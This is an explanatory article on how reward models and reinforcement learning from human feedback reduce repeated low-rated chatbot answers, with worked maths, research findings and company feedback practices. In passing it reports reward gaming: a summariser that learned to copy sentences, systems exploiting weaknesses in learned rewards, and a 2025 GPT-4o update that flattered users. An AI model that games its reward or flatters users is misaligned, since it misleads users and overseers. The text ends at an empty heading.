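# How reward models and reinforcement learning from human feedback reduce repetition of low-rated outputs

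## Language models, ratings and three kinds of repetition

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to fit people's judgements of its answers. People compare or rate the model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from those ratings to give any new answer a single score, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score higher. This training uses reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that scored high. As a result, the chatbot is less likely to give the kinds of answer that people rated low.

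### Probabilities over answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To produce an answer, software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. This random selection is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers.

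The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it. With *x* for the prompt and *y* for an answer of *n* tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x)\cdot\pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\cdots\pi(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

The symbol π stands for the policy, which in reinforcement learning is the rule that picks the next action. In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) treat the text so far as the situation, the next token as the action, and the language model as the policy.

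Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the model gives the first token "Sydney" a probability of 0.73 and "Canberra" 0.27. After "Sydney" it gives a full stop 0.8, and after the full stop it gives the end marker 0.9. The exact answer "Sydney." then has a probability of 0.73 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.53, so roughly 530 of every thousand people who ask will get it. Others will get variants such as "Sydney, which lies on the east coast", and if none of these variants includes a correction, 73% of all answers are wrong in the same way.

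A language model samples each answer to a given prompt from the same probabilities, so it can repeat a low-rated answer without any memory of having given it. The answer keeps appearing at the same rate until something changes those probabilities, and a thumbs-down has no effect on them until someone trains the model on it.

Developers have one simple control during sampling, the temperature. The model first computes a raw number for each token, the logit, and the token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to that number. Temperature *T* divides every logit before the probabilities are calculated. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set *T* to 0.7 for some of their experiments to improve the quality of the text. In the Australian example, the two logits are 1 apart. At *T* = 0.7 the gap grows to about 1.43, and the probability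 of "Sydney" rises from 0.73 to 0.81. At *T* = 0 the software always takes the most likely token, so the answer is always "Sydney". A low temperature makes unlikely answers rarer, whether they are good or bad, and likely answers more common. It cannot remove a bad answer that already has a high probability.

### Three senses of repetition

Writers on language models use "repetition" for three different things, and training on ratings affects them differently.

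**Recurrence** means that the model produces again, on a later occasion, an answer of a kind that raters scored low. One user asks for the capital of Australia, reads "Sydney." and marks it wrong; on Thursday another user asks and reads "It's Sydney." The wording differs and the kind is the same. The rate of recurrence is therefore a sum, the total probability of every answer of that kind:

$$P(K \mid x) = \sum_{y \in K} \pi(y \mid x)$$

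Here *K* is the set of answers of the low-rated kind. Training reduces recurrence when it lowers this sum. Making one wording less likely does not reduce recurrence if a paraphrase takes its place.

**Looping** means that the model repeats the same words or sentences within one text. For example, it might write "The museum opens at nine" over and over until the software cuts it off.

**Sameness** means that separate answers resemble each other, whether they respond to one prompt or to several. For example, eight out of ten people who ask for a kitten name might get "Luna", or a poem about the sea and a poem about a city might both end with a whisper in the dark. Papers call this mode collapse or diversity collapse.

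A rater can see when a text loops and mark it down, so training can reduce looping. Sameness across answers is harder to notice, because people usually judge only a few answers at a time, and a rater who sees the name "Luna" once has no reason to object to it.

Training on ratings directly targets recurrence. It affects looping only to the extent that loops appear in the rated answers and raters dislike them. It can make sameness worse, because probabilities must add up to one, so the probability that training takes from low-rated answers goes to the others.

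### The stages of training

Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, most of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they then train it to imitate example answers. Next, they sample answers from the model, have people rate them, and fit the reward model to those ratings. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and the training algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers and lowers that of low-scoring ones. The word "policy" usually refers to the model while this last stage is changing it. The starting model, which most papers call the "reference model", is the model as it was just before this stage.

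A language model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B was given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It wrote "George W. Bush" and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later stages of training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. Wolfe's *The Story of RLHF* describes output straight after pretraining as repetitive and uninteresting, but does not distinguish loops from sameness.

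SFT fixes much of this. It uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but on a far smaller, more carefully prepared set of questions and answers. Developers usually exclude the questions from the objective so the model learns to write replies rather than predict what users will ask.

Imitation training does not mark any answer as one to avoid. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that its objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. The objective also pushes the model to put probability on every human example, including the poor ones. An SFT example with the answer "Canberra" makes "Sydney" less likely on that prompt only because the probabilities must add up to one. On a question the examples never cover, nothing directly lowers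 the probability of the wrong answer. Ratings supply this negative signal. According to Lambert, SFT adjusts the model token by token towards a given text, while RLHF uses feedback on the whole answer, including negative feedback.

### From video games to chatbots

The method began outside language, with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The team wanted to train systems on tasks that people can recognise when they see them done but cannot easily demonstrate or reduce to a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. A model fitted to those choices then supplied the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with the game or simulator, which took between 30 minutes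 and five hours of human time on the main set of tasks. The team also found that it had to keep collecting comparisons during training, because otherwise the system could exploit weaknesses in the learned reward.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to text in 2019, using a version of GPT-2. Their raters chose the best of four continuations. About 5,000 choices were enough to shift the model's style, and people preferred the result to the untuned model's text 86% of the time. In summarising, however, after 60,000 choices the model became what the team called a "smart copier", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped the irrelevant opening. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and some raters seem to have used copying as a quick test of accuracy. The ratings had unintentionally encouraged a kind of sameness, in which the model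 relied on the same habit across many articles.

Stiennon and colleagues kept closer contact with their raters and gathered 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of the team's 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate examples. Some of the advantage came from the longer summaries that the models trained on feedback wrote, and controlling for length lowered the preference by about 5%.

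In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the whole sequence to general requests and called the result InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers. The SFT stage used about 13,000 prompts with example answers, the reward model about 33,000 prompts with ranked answers, and reinforcement learning about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

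In that paper, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. With a prompt asking for respectful language, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Both kinds of bad answer became rarer but did not disappear. However, these figures compare GPT-3 with the finished model, so they reflect the combined effect of SFT and reinforcement learning and don't show how much the ratings contributed. Later in 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it said it had trained with the same methods apart from slight differences in data collection.

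### Where the scores come from now

Developers have since added other sources of scores. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes human feedback, automatic checks and rubrics. The last stage works in much the same way whatever the source, because the algorithm adjusts the probability of each answer according to its score. But the source determines which answers count as low-rated and what mistakes the scores contain.

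Automatic checks suit mathematics and programming, where software can compare a result with a known solution or run the code against tests. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 on about a million supervised fine-tuning examples, then on about a million pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with automatic checks on only some 10,000 prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists the same order for the institute's later model: supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning on such pairs, then reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied much more on automatic checks to train its reasoning model R1, and used reward models for general preferences only in a final mixed round. Even so, according to Lambert, reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model.

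Where no check exists, an AI model can replace the human rater. Anthropic introduced the best-known version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. People write a list of principles, and a model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own answers, which provides training material for SFT. A model then picks the better of two answers according to a principle, and these choices serve as ratings. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and one from a leading AI model less than a cent. He describes human ratings as noisy with little bias, and AI ratings as biased with little noise. This difference matters for recurrence because one rater's random errors tend to average out over thousands of comparisons, while a rater that consistently prefers the wrong thing passes that preference on every time.

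Rubrics break the judgement into parts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual form, in which each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria and an AI model judges whether the answer meets each one. Good features have positive weights and faults have negative ones. In a plain sum, an answer that meets criteria worth 5 and 3 and has a fault worth −2 scores 6.

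A rubric can directly penalise repetition within an answer. Lambert reproduces one for a response to a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The response must give exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and every example should add something without redundancy. An answer that listed the same Egyptian amulet under five names would fail. But the judge reads one answer at a time, so the rubric can't penalise a model for giving every curator the same five artefacts.

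DeepSeek went further with its next generation of models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for tasks software cannot easily check, the company dropped the conventional reward model, which gives a single score and needs many human labels. Instead, the language model being trained also acts as the judge, guided by rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. The company still uses a small, varied set of human annotations. Not all developers have followed. Nvidia has trained models on a mix of human preferences and AI feedback, and Lambert reports that companies across the industry still regard human data as a major technical advantage.

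## Turning human ratings into a reward model

Many developers, though no longer DeepSeek, still train the conventional reward model on human comparisons. They sample several answers to one prompt, and a person picks the best one or ranks them all. Comparisons avoid the inconsistency of scores, since one person's seven out of ten may be another person's five.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons for an early chat assistant. Crowdworkers talked with a model and saw two possible replies at each turn. Those asking for help picked the more helpful and honest reply. Those trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful reply, which then counted as the worse of the two. The first batch contained about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.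 Roughly 20 people supplied about 80% of the data, so a small group's preferences strongly influenced it.

Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per prompt by asking their contractors to rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give six and nine give 36. The team first shuffled all the comparisons together. Because the same answer appeared in several pairs, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. The team fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

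### Replacing the output layer

The reward model usually begins as a copy of the language model after SFT. The language model's last layer turns an internal list of numbers into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. Developers replace that layer with one that returns a single number.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) describe the details in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which reproduces OpenAI's work on summaries. They gave the new layer random weights, so its first scores were meaningless, but the rest of the network kept what it had learned about language. The altered model returns a number at every token, and the team used only the one at the marker that ends the answer, because only there has the model processed the whole text. In one of their examples, the numbers before the end marker were almost all negative, but the answer's score was 0.65, the number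 at the marker.

### Fitting the scores to the comparisons

Training then adjusts the network until its scores predict people's choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. With *r*(*A*) for the score of answer *A*:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

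The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. For each comparison, the training algorithm computes a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice the person made:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser}))$$

Suppose answer *A* scores 1.2 and answer *B* scores 0.2. From this gap of 1, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer *A*. The loss is 0.31 if the rater prefers *A* and 1.31 if the rater prefers *B*. Training raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's in proportion to the size of the loss's slope, which equals one minus the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. That is 0.27 if the rater prefers *A* and 0.73 if the rater prefers *B*.

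| Winner's score minus loser's | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

When raters disagree about the same pair, training pushes the gap between the two scores in both directions until the model's prediction matches the split. If seven out of ten people prefer *A*, the gap settles at log(7/3), or about 0.85, where the model predicts 70%. Random mistakes by raters therefore narrow gaps without reversing them. If 90% of careful raters would prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney", the matching gap is 2.2. If raters click the wrong button 15% of the time, only 78% of the recorded ratings favor "Canberra", and the gap shrinks to about 1.3.

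Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 give the same 73%. A score of −7 is therefore not bad in itself, and scores for answers to different prompts, such as an answer about Australia and a kitten name, can't be compared to find the better answer. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues partly fixed this by shifting all scores so that the answers their contractors had written averaged zero.

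Bai and colleagues checked whether the gap between two answers' scores predicted how often people preferred the higher-scoring one. The predictions were very accurate for a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. For a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, people preferred the higher-scoring answer slightly more often than predicted. A score gap of 1 equals 174 Elo points, the unit used for chess ratings.

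### Scoring answers that nobody rated

During reinforcement learning, the language model produces new answers that no rater has seen, and the reward model has to score them all. It can do this because training on human ratings adjusts weights it uses to score many answers, rather than storing a list of rated answers.

For example, a toy reward model might score an answer by adding up one weight for each feature the answer has. The three features are naming Sydney, naming Canberra and being one word long. All the weights start at zero, so when a rater prefers "Canberra." to "Sydney.", the correction is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the weight for naming Sydney falls to −0.5 and the weight for naming Canberra rises to 0.5. The weight for being one word long stays at zero because both answers have that feature and the two corrections cancel out.

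If a chatbot then writes "It's Sydney, of course," the sentence scores −0.5 even though nobody has rated it, and the model predicts that 73% of people would prefer an answer that names Canberra. One rating has lowered the score of every wording of the same mistake, which is necessary to make the mistake less frequent. It has also lowered the score of "Sydney is the largest city in Australia", a correct answer to another question. A real reward model can combine the question and the answer in its features, and with enough comparisons it learns to score the two cases differently. With too few comparisons, a bad rating affects as many other answers as a good one.

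*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* looked for such features inside a reward model of about seven billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's comparisons. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that splits the reward model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. The researcher switched components off one at a time to measure how each changed the score. One component lowered the score when the text repeated itself. The effect was largest for exact repeats and small for paraphrases, which suggests that ratings can teach a reward model to penalise exact repetition but may do less to discourage paraphrased repetition. Another component lowered the score when the answer was "I don't know", and switching it off raised one reply's score from 4.79 to 6.02.

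Web addresses also lowered the score, which a reader traced to the comparisons. The opening of a web address appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 comparisons and only in the preferred answer in 199. If nothing else distinguished those answers, the Bradley–Terry formula would fit the counts with a penalty of log(940/199), or about 1.55, for any address, real or invented. The raters had judged particular links, but the model learned to penalize links in general. It was small and had learned from only part of the data, so better reward models may have subtler rules.

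Bai and colleagues found a more serious error of the same type. Their reward models strongly favoured a fluent account of the US presidential election over a reply that admitted ignorance, even though the account put the number of electors at 270 instead of 538. This may have happened because the team wrote the account themselves, while the reward models had trained only on text from language models. In all three confident mistakes on this test, the reward models scored a polished but misleading reply above an honest but unhelpful one.

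A reward model also depends on the skills of the language model it is built on, because it can't mark down a wrong calculation unless it can detect the error. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models under matched conditions. Those built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model beat 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama at mathematics, a subject in which the Qwen family is strong.

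### How often raters disagree

Two people who see the same pair of answers often disagree about which is better. In the InstructGPT project, the contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues compared these rates with the 73% that Stiennon and colleagues had measured among researchers judging summaries. Bai and colleagues instead measured agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and found only about 63%. They had chosen the crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and conversation and had not screened them for agreement.

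Disagreement among raters limits how accurate a reward model can be. Suppose raters are interchangeable and any two agree 72.6% of the time. If they all agree on some pairs of outputs and split evenly on the rest, a model that always picks the majority's choice would match an individual rater 72.6% of the time. If every pair instead splits raters 84 to 16, the model would match a rater 84% of the time. The true limit lies between these figures. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues reached 72.4% accuracy on the people whose choices they had learned from, so they may have been close to the limit.

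The team also tested how well the reward model predicted the preferences of people whose ratings it had not been trained on. They divided their contractors into five groups, trained on ratings from four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell only to 69.6%, which is evidence that the model had learned more than individual quirks, although all the contractors came through the same hiring process.

Raters can also agree on a wrong judgment. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts, and the workers often preferred replies containing links that did not work. Overall, though, raters in the same company's comparisons still tended to prefer replies without web addresses, as the reader's count showed. When a rater accepts an invented link as a point in a reply's favour, training on that rating makes invented links more likely to recur.

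### What happens to a thumbs-down

Most people who rate a chatbot's answers are its users, who do so by pressing a button. Several companies have described, in varying detail, what they do with these ratings.

OpenAI has been the most specific. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users. It did not disclose how much weight the new signal had. An earlier company statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), described training on thumbs feedback as normal practice, but Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper who had left the company, understood the added reward to be a first for OpenAI. He called using such data "risky" in remarks quoted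 in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*.

Pressing the feedback button sends the conversation along with the rating. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that the entire conversation may go into training, even if the user has opted out of training in general. For Anthropic's business products, *Is my data used for model training?* says the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's identity before using it, and may train models on it.

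Google relies more visibly on human review. *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* describes a "Bad response" button with an optional list of reasons, such as that the answer was offensive or unsafe. Trained teams review what users send. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) adds that reviewers of a sample of chats judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later answers. A reviewer's improved answer is more useful than a thumbs-down alone because it can be compared with the original answer.

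When a user clicks a rating, the model stays the same. The click creates a record, which the company may later include in a training run with very many others. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a rating could easily wait two months before it had any effect. An engineer also can't simply delete the answer "Sydney", because its probability comes from weights that the model uses for every other answer. Correcting it takes many examples that push those weights in the same direction, and the training has to leave the good answers intact.

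A single thumbs-down can reflect the prompt as well as the answer, whereas comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels out the prompt's effect. For example, people who ask whether they will get a tax refund may give a correct answer a thumbs-down because they dislike it, and a model fitted directly to such ratings would lower the scores of all answers about tax.

### Training on single good or bad labels

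*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on answers that people have individually marked as good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

For each labelled answer, the method computes the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model:

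$$\ell = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

A negative ℓ means that training has made the answer rarer. The reference point, *z*₀, is the average of ℓ over the policy's own answers, which measures how far the policy has moved as a whole. With a constant *c*, and equal weight on good and bad examples, the losses are:

$$\text{good answer: } 1 - \sigma\big(c\,(\ell - z_0)\big) \qquad\quad \text{bad answer: } 1 - \sigma\big(c\,(z_0 - \ell)\big)$$

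For a bad answer with *z*₀ at zero and *c* at its usual value of 0.1, ℓ is zero and the loss is 0.50 before training. If training makes the answer ten times less likely, ℓ drops to −2.3 and the loss falls to 0.44. The loss keeps falling as the answer becomes less likely, but more and more slowly.

Because of this shape, an answer whose ℓ is extreme in either direction hardly affects KTO training. This protects the policy from mislabelled examples, but it can also make training ignore correct labels on examples that are hard to learn. The Bradley–Terry loss instead makes the largest correction when a label contradicts the scores, as the last row of the table above shows.

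The team compared KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which also works without a separate reward model but trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. To get single labels for KTO, they marked every preferred answer good and every rejected one bad. On a test of school mathematics, the model trained with KTO got 53.5% right, compared with 40.0% for DPO. With a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, the team then discarded 90% of the good examples and gave extra weight to the rest, and KTO still did at least as well as DPO with all the data. In a third test, they kept only one answer per prompt for KTO. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the KTO model's answers to the reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO, a difference within the margin of error.

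These results show that paired data is not essential. They are weaker evidence about thumbs ratings, because the labels came from datasets of ranked answers rather than from people who chose to press a button. KTO's weights on good and bad examples suit the aim of making bad answers rare. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results by giving good examples somewhat more total weight than bad ones, but they suggested giving bad examples more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

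### AI judges, and how accurate the scores are

When an AI judge supplies the comparisons, as in Constitutional AI, the reward model is still fitted to them using the Bradley–Terry model. If the judge instead scores answers directly, with or without a rubric, its scores replace the reward model's.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) compares such a judge with people. It had 468 online workers assess 900 chatbot responses, with about five assessments per response. On a statistic where 1 is perfect agreement, OpenAI's o3 model scored 0.583 against the average human rating, while individual workers scored 0.320 against the average of the others. So on this task the judge agreed with the crowd more closely than a typical worker did. The crowd may still have been wrong, and when the researchers looked through the disagreements by hand, they tended to side with the model.

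Malik and colleagues built a test of 1,865 prompts to compare reward models and AI judges on equal terms. For most prompts, the model scores one good answer and three bad ones, and it passes if the good answer gets the highest score. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best system they tested was a trained reward model with eight billion parameters, which outperformed much larger general models acting as judges.

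| Scores in % | Average | Facts | Exact instructions | Maths | Safety | Staying on topic | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 as judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

Scores are lowest in the column for instructions such as answering without the letter u. Even the best system put a rule-breaking answer first about a third of the time. Reinforcement learning with such scores would do little to stop a model from breaking these instructions again. A simple program that checks for the letter is more reliable.

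The last column is relevant to repetitive output. "Name a colour of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should give them similar scores while putting all of them well above "brown". If it scores "red" at 2 and "green" at 1, it predicts that 73% of people prefer red to green, and training would push the policy towards always answering "red". The test checks that the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A judge asked to pick a single best answer cannot express such a tie. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves these questions out because they do not fit its format, which gives AI judges four shuffled answers and sometimes an extra evaluation guide.

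### When an accurate reward model teaches slowly

A reward model that scores higher on a benchmark does not always lead to a better chatbot. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results in training.

The newer benchmark predicts how well a reward model picks the best of several answers better than it predicts how well the reward model works in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers from the same language model, and benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen answers. They then used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. Those with scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Some of the top scorers barely helped, typically when developers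 had built them from a different version of the language model than the one being trained.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give a likely part of the explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are for the answers the policy usually gives. The team measured this spread as the variance of those scores.

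For the policy that answers "Sydney" 73% of the time and "Canberra" 27%, one reward model might score the two answers −0.5 and 0.5. Another might score them −0.05 and 0.05 and have large gaps only for gibberish that the policy never writes. Both rank Canberra higher, so both are perfectly accurate on this pair. But the variance of the reward across the policy's answers is 0.197 with the first model and 0.00197 with the second. The second model therefore gives a much weaker training signal, and "Sydney" becomes rarer only slowly.

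Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average score by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. A hundredfold drop in variance raises that minimum time by a factor of about 4.6. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer, they also proved that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that is nearly always inaccurate. Training with the inaccurate model is fast because it gives a high score to one good answer, and its ranking of the other answers hardly matters.

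They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using an existing reward model to stand in for human judgement. Five trained reward models ranked pairs of the policy's own answers correctly between 59% and 66% of the time. A sixth had perfect accuracy because the team made it from the stand-in model by compressing its scores without changing their order. Its variance was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the others, and it improved the policy more slowly. After one pass through the data, the correlation with real improvement was 0.83 for variance and 0.94 for the average of variance and accuracy.

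Those correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the team built to be an extreme case. The advantage of the less accurate models was also temporary. With longer training, their gains levelled off sooner and could reverse. In a further test with publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance model produced the largest increase in the scores it gave, but the model was inaccurate and the real quality of the answers did not rise as much. To make a bad answer rarer, a reward model has to score it clearly below the better ones.

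## How reinforcement learning lowers the probability of a low-scoring answer

Once a reward model can score any answer, developers can use the scores to train the policy in small steps. Each step moves probability from answers that score below the policy's average on a prompt to answers that score above it, so low-scoring answers recur less often.

### One training step

The policy samples answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each answer. The training algorithm then calculates each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the estimated average score of the policy's answers to that prompt. An answer that scores 2 has an advantage of 0.5 if the policy averages 1.5 on that prompt, and −1 if it averages 3. Scores for different prompts have no common zero, so the algorithm must subtract the average before it can treat them alike.

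The algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the log-probability of sampled answers with a positive advantage and lower it for those with a negative advantage. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. Next, the algorithm discards these answers and samples new ones from the updated policy.

In their summarising experiments, Huang and colleagues sampled a million answers in about 2,000 batches of 512. They had some 117,000 prompts, so each prompt came up only eight or nine times, and few corrections act directly on any one prompt. If a bad kind of answer becomes rare on that prompt, most of the change has to come from training on other prompts.

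An answer that reaches the length limit without an end marker has no valid score, so Huang and colleagues gave it a fixed −1.

### The policy gradient

Developers want to raise the policy's average score. For one prompt *x*, this average is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights of the policy, π(*y* | *x*) is the probability of answer *y*, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is its score. The gradient, written ∇, lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. Nobody can add up the sum over all possible answers, but a rule of calculus helps: the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. This turns the sum into an average over answers that the policy itself samples, which a computer can estimate from a batch:

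$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\,(r(x, y) - b(x))\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

𝔼 is the average over answers *y* drawn from the policy. The baseline *b*(*x*) does not depend on the answer and is usually an estimate of the average score, so *r* − *b* is the advantage. Each training step adds this gradient, multiplied by a small step size, to the weights.

Subtracting the baseline does not change the average gradient. The probabilities of all answers sum to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and multiplying each gradient by the same constant leaves that sum at zero.

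### A worked example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and the policy has a separate logit for each. The exact gradient then takes a simple form. The slope for an answer's logit is its probability times its advantage:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Here *z*ᵢ is the logit of answer *i*, and *r̄* is the average score. If three answers have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and scores of 1, 0 and −1, the average is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The table shows two steps of size 1.

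| | Best | Middling | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Probability at the start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Advantage (average score 0.30) | 0.70 | −0.30 | −1.30 |
| Change in logit, step 1 | 0.35 | −0.09 | −0.26 |
| Probability after step 1 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Advantage (average score 0.49) | 0.51 | −0.49 | −1.49 |
| Change in logit, step 2 | 0.32 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| Probability after step 2 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

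Each new probability is the old one multiplied by *e* raised to the change in its logit, then divided by the total of these products. In the first step, the products are 0.71, 0.27 and 0.15, which add up to 1.14, so the new probabilities are 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14.

The middling answer, which scores 0, also loses probability because the policy's average score is already 0.3. If the policy had started with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, its average would have been −0.3, and the same answer would have gained probability. As the policy improves, answers that used to be above average fall below it.

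In the second step, the worst answer is further below average, with an advantage of −1.49 instead of −1.30. But the push on its logit shrinks from 0.26 to 0.20, because the push equals probability times advantage and the answer's probability has dropped from 0.20 to 0.14. This continues in later steps, which is one reason bad answers become rare without disappearing. The push on the middling answer grows from 0.09 to 0.12, because its probability has fallen less and the average has risen.

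### What a single sample does

In practice, training uses sampled answers, and an update from one sample can change the probabilities quite differently from the exact step. If the policy samples answer *y* with advantage *A*, the logit of *y* changes by *A* × (1 − π(*y*)), and the logit of every other answer *j* changes by −*A* × π(*j*).

If the probabilities again start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the policy samples the worst answer, that answer's logit drops by 1.04 and its probability falls from 0.20 to 0.05. The middling answer stays at about 0.30. If the policy samples the best answer instead, the worst falls to 0.15 even though it was not sampled. If the policy samples the middling answer, the update lowers that answer's probability and raises the other two, so the worst rises slightly, to about 0.205. Averaged over many samples in the right proportions, these changes equal the exact step.

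The baseline makes this averaging much less noisy. Adding 100 to all three scores leaves every comparison between answers unchanged, but without a baseline, training then pushes up every sampled answer, including the worst. Sampling the worst answer raises its logit by 79.2, while sampling either of the others lowers that logit by about 20. The average over many samples is still −0.26, but each sample is off by tens of units, and a batch of ordinary size would mostly contain noise. With a baseline of 100.3, the changes to that logit are −1.04, 0.06 and −0.14, depending on which answer is sampled.

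### Three ways an answer can lose probability

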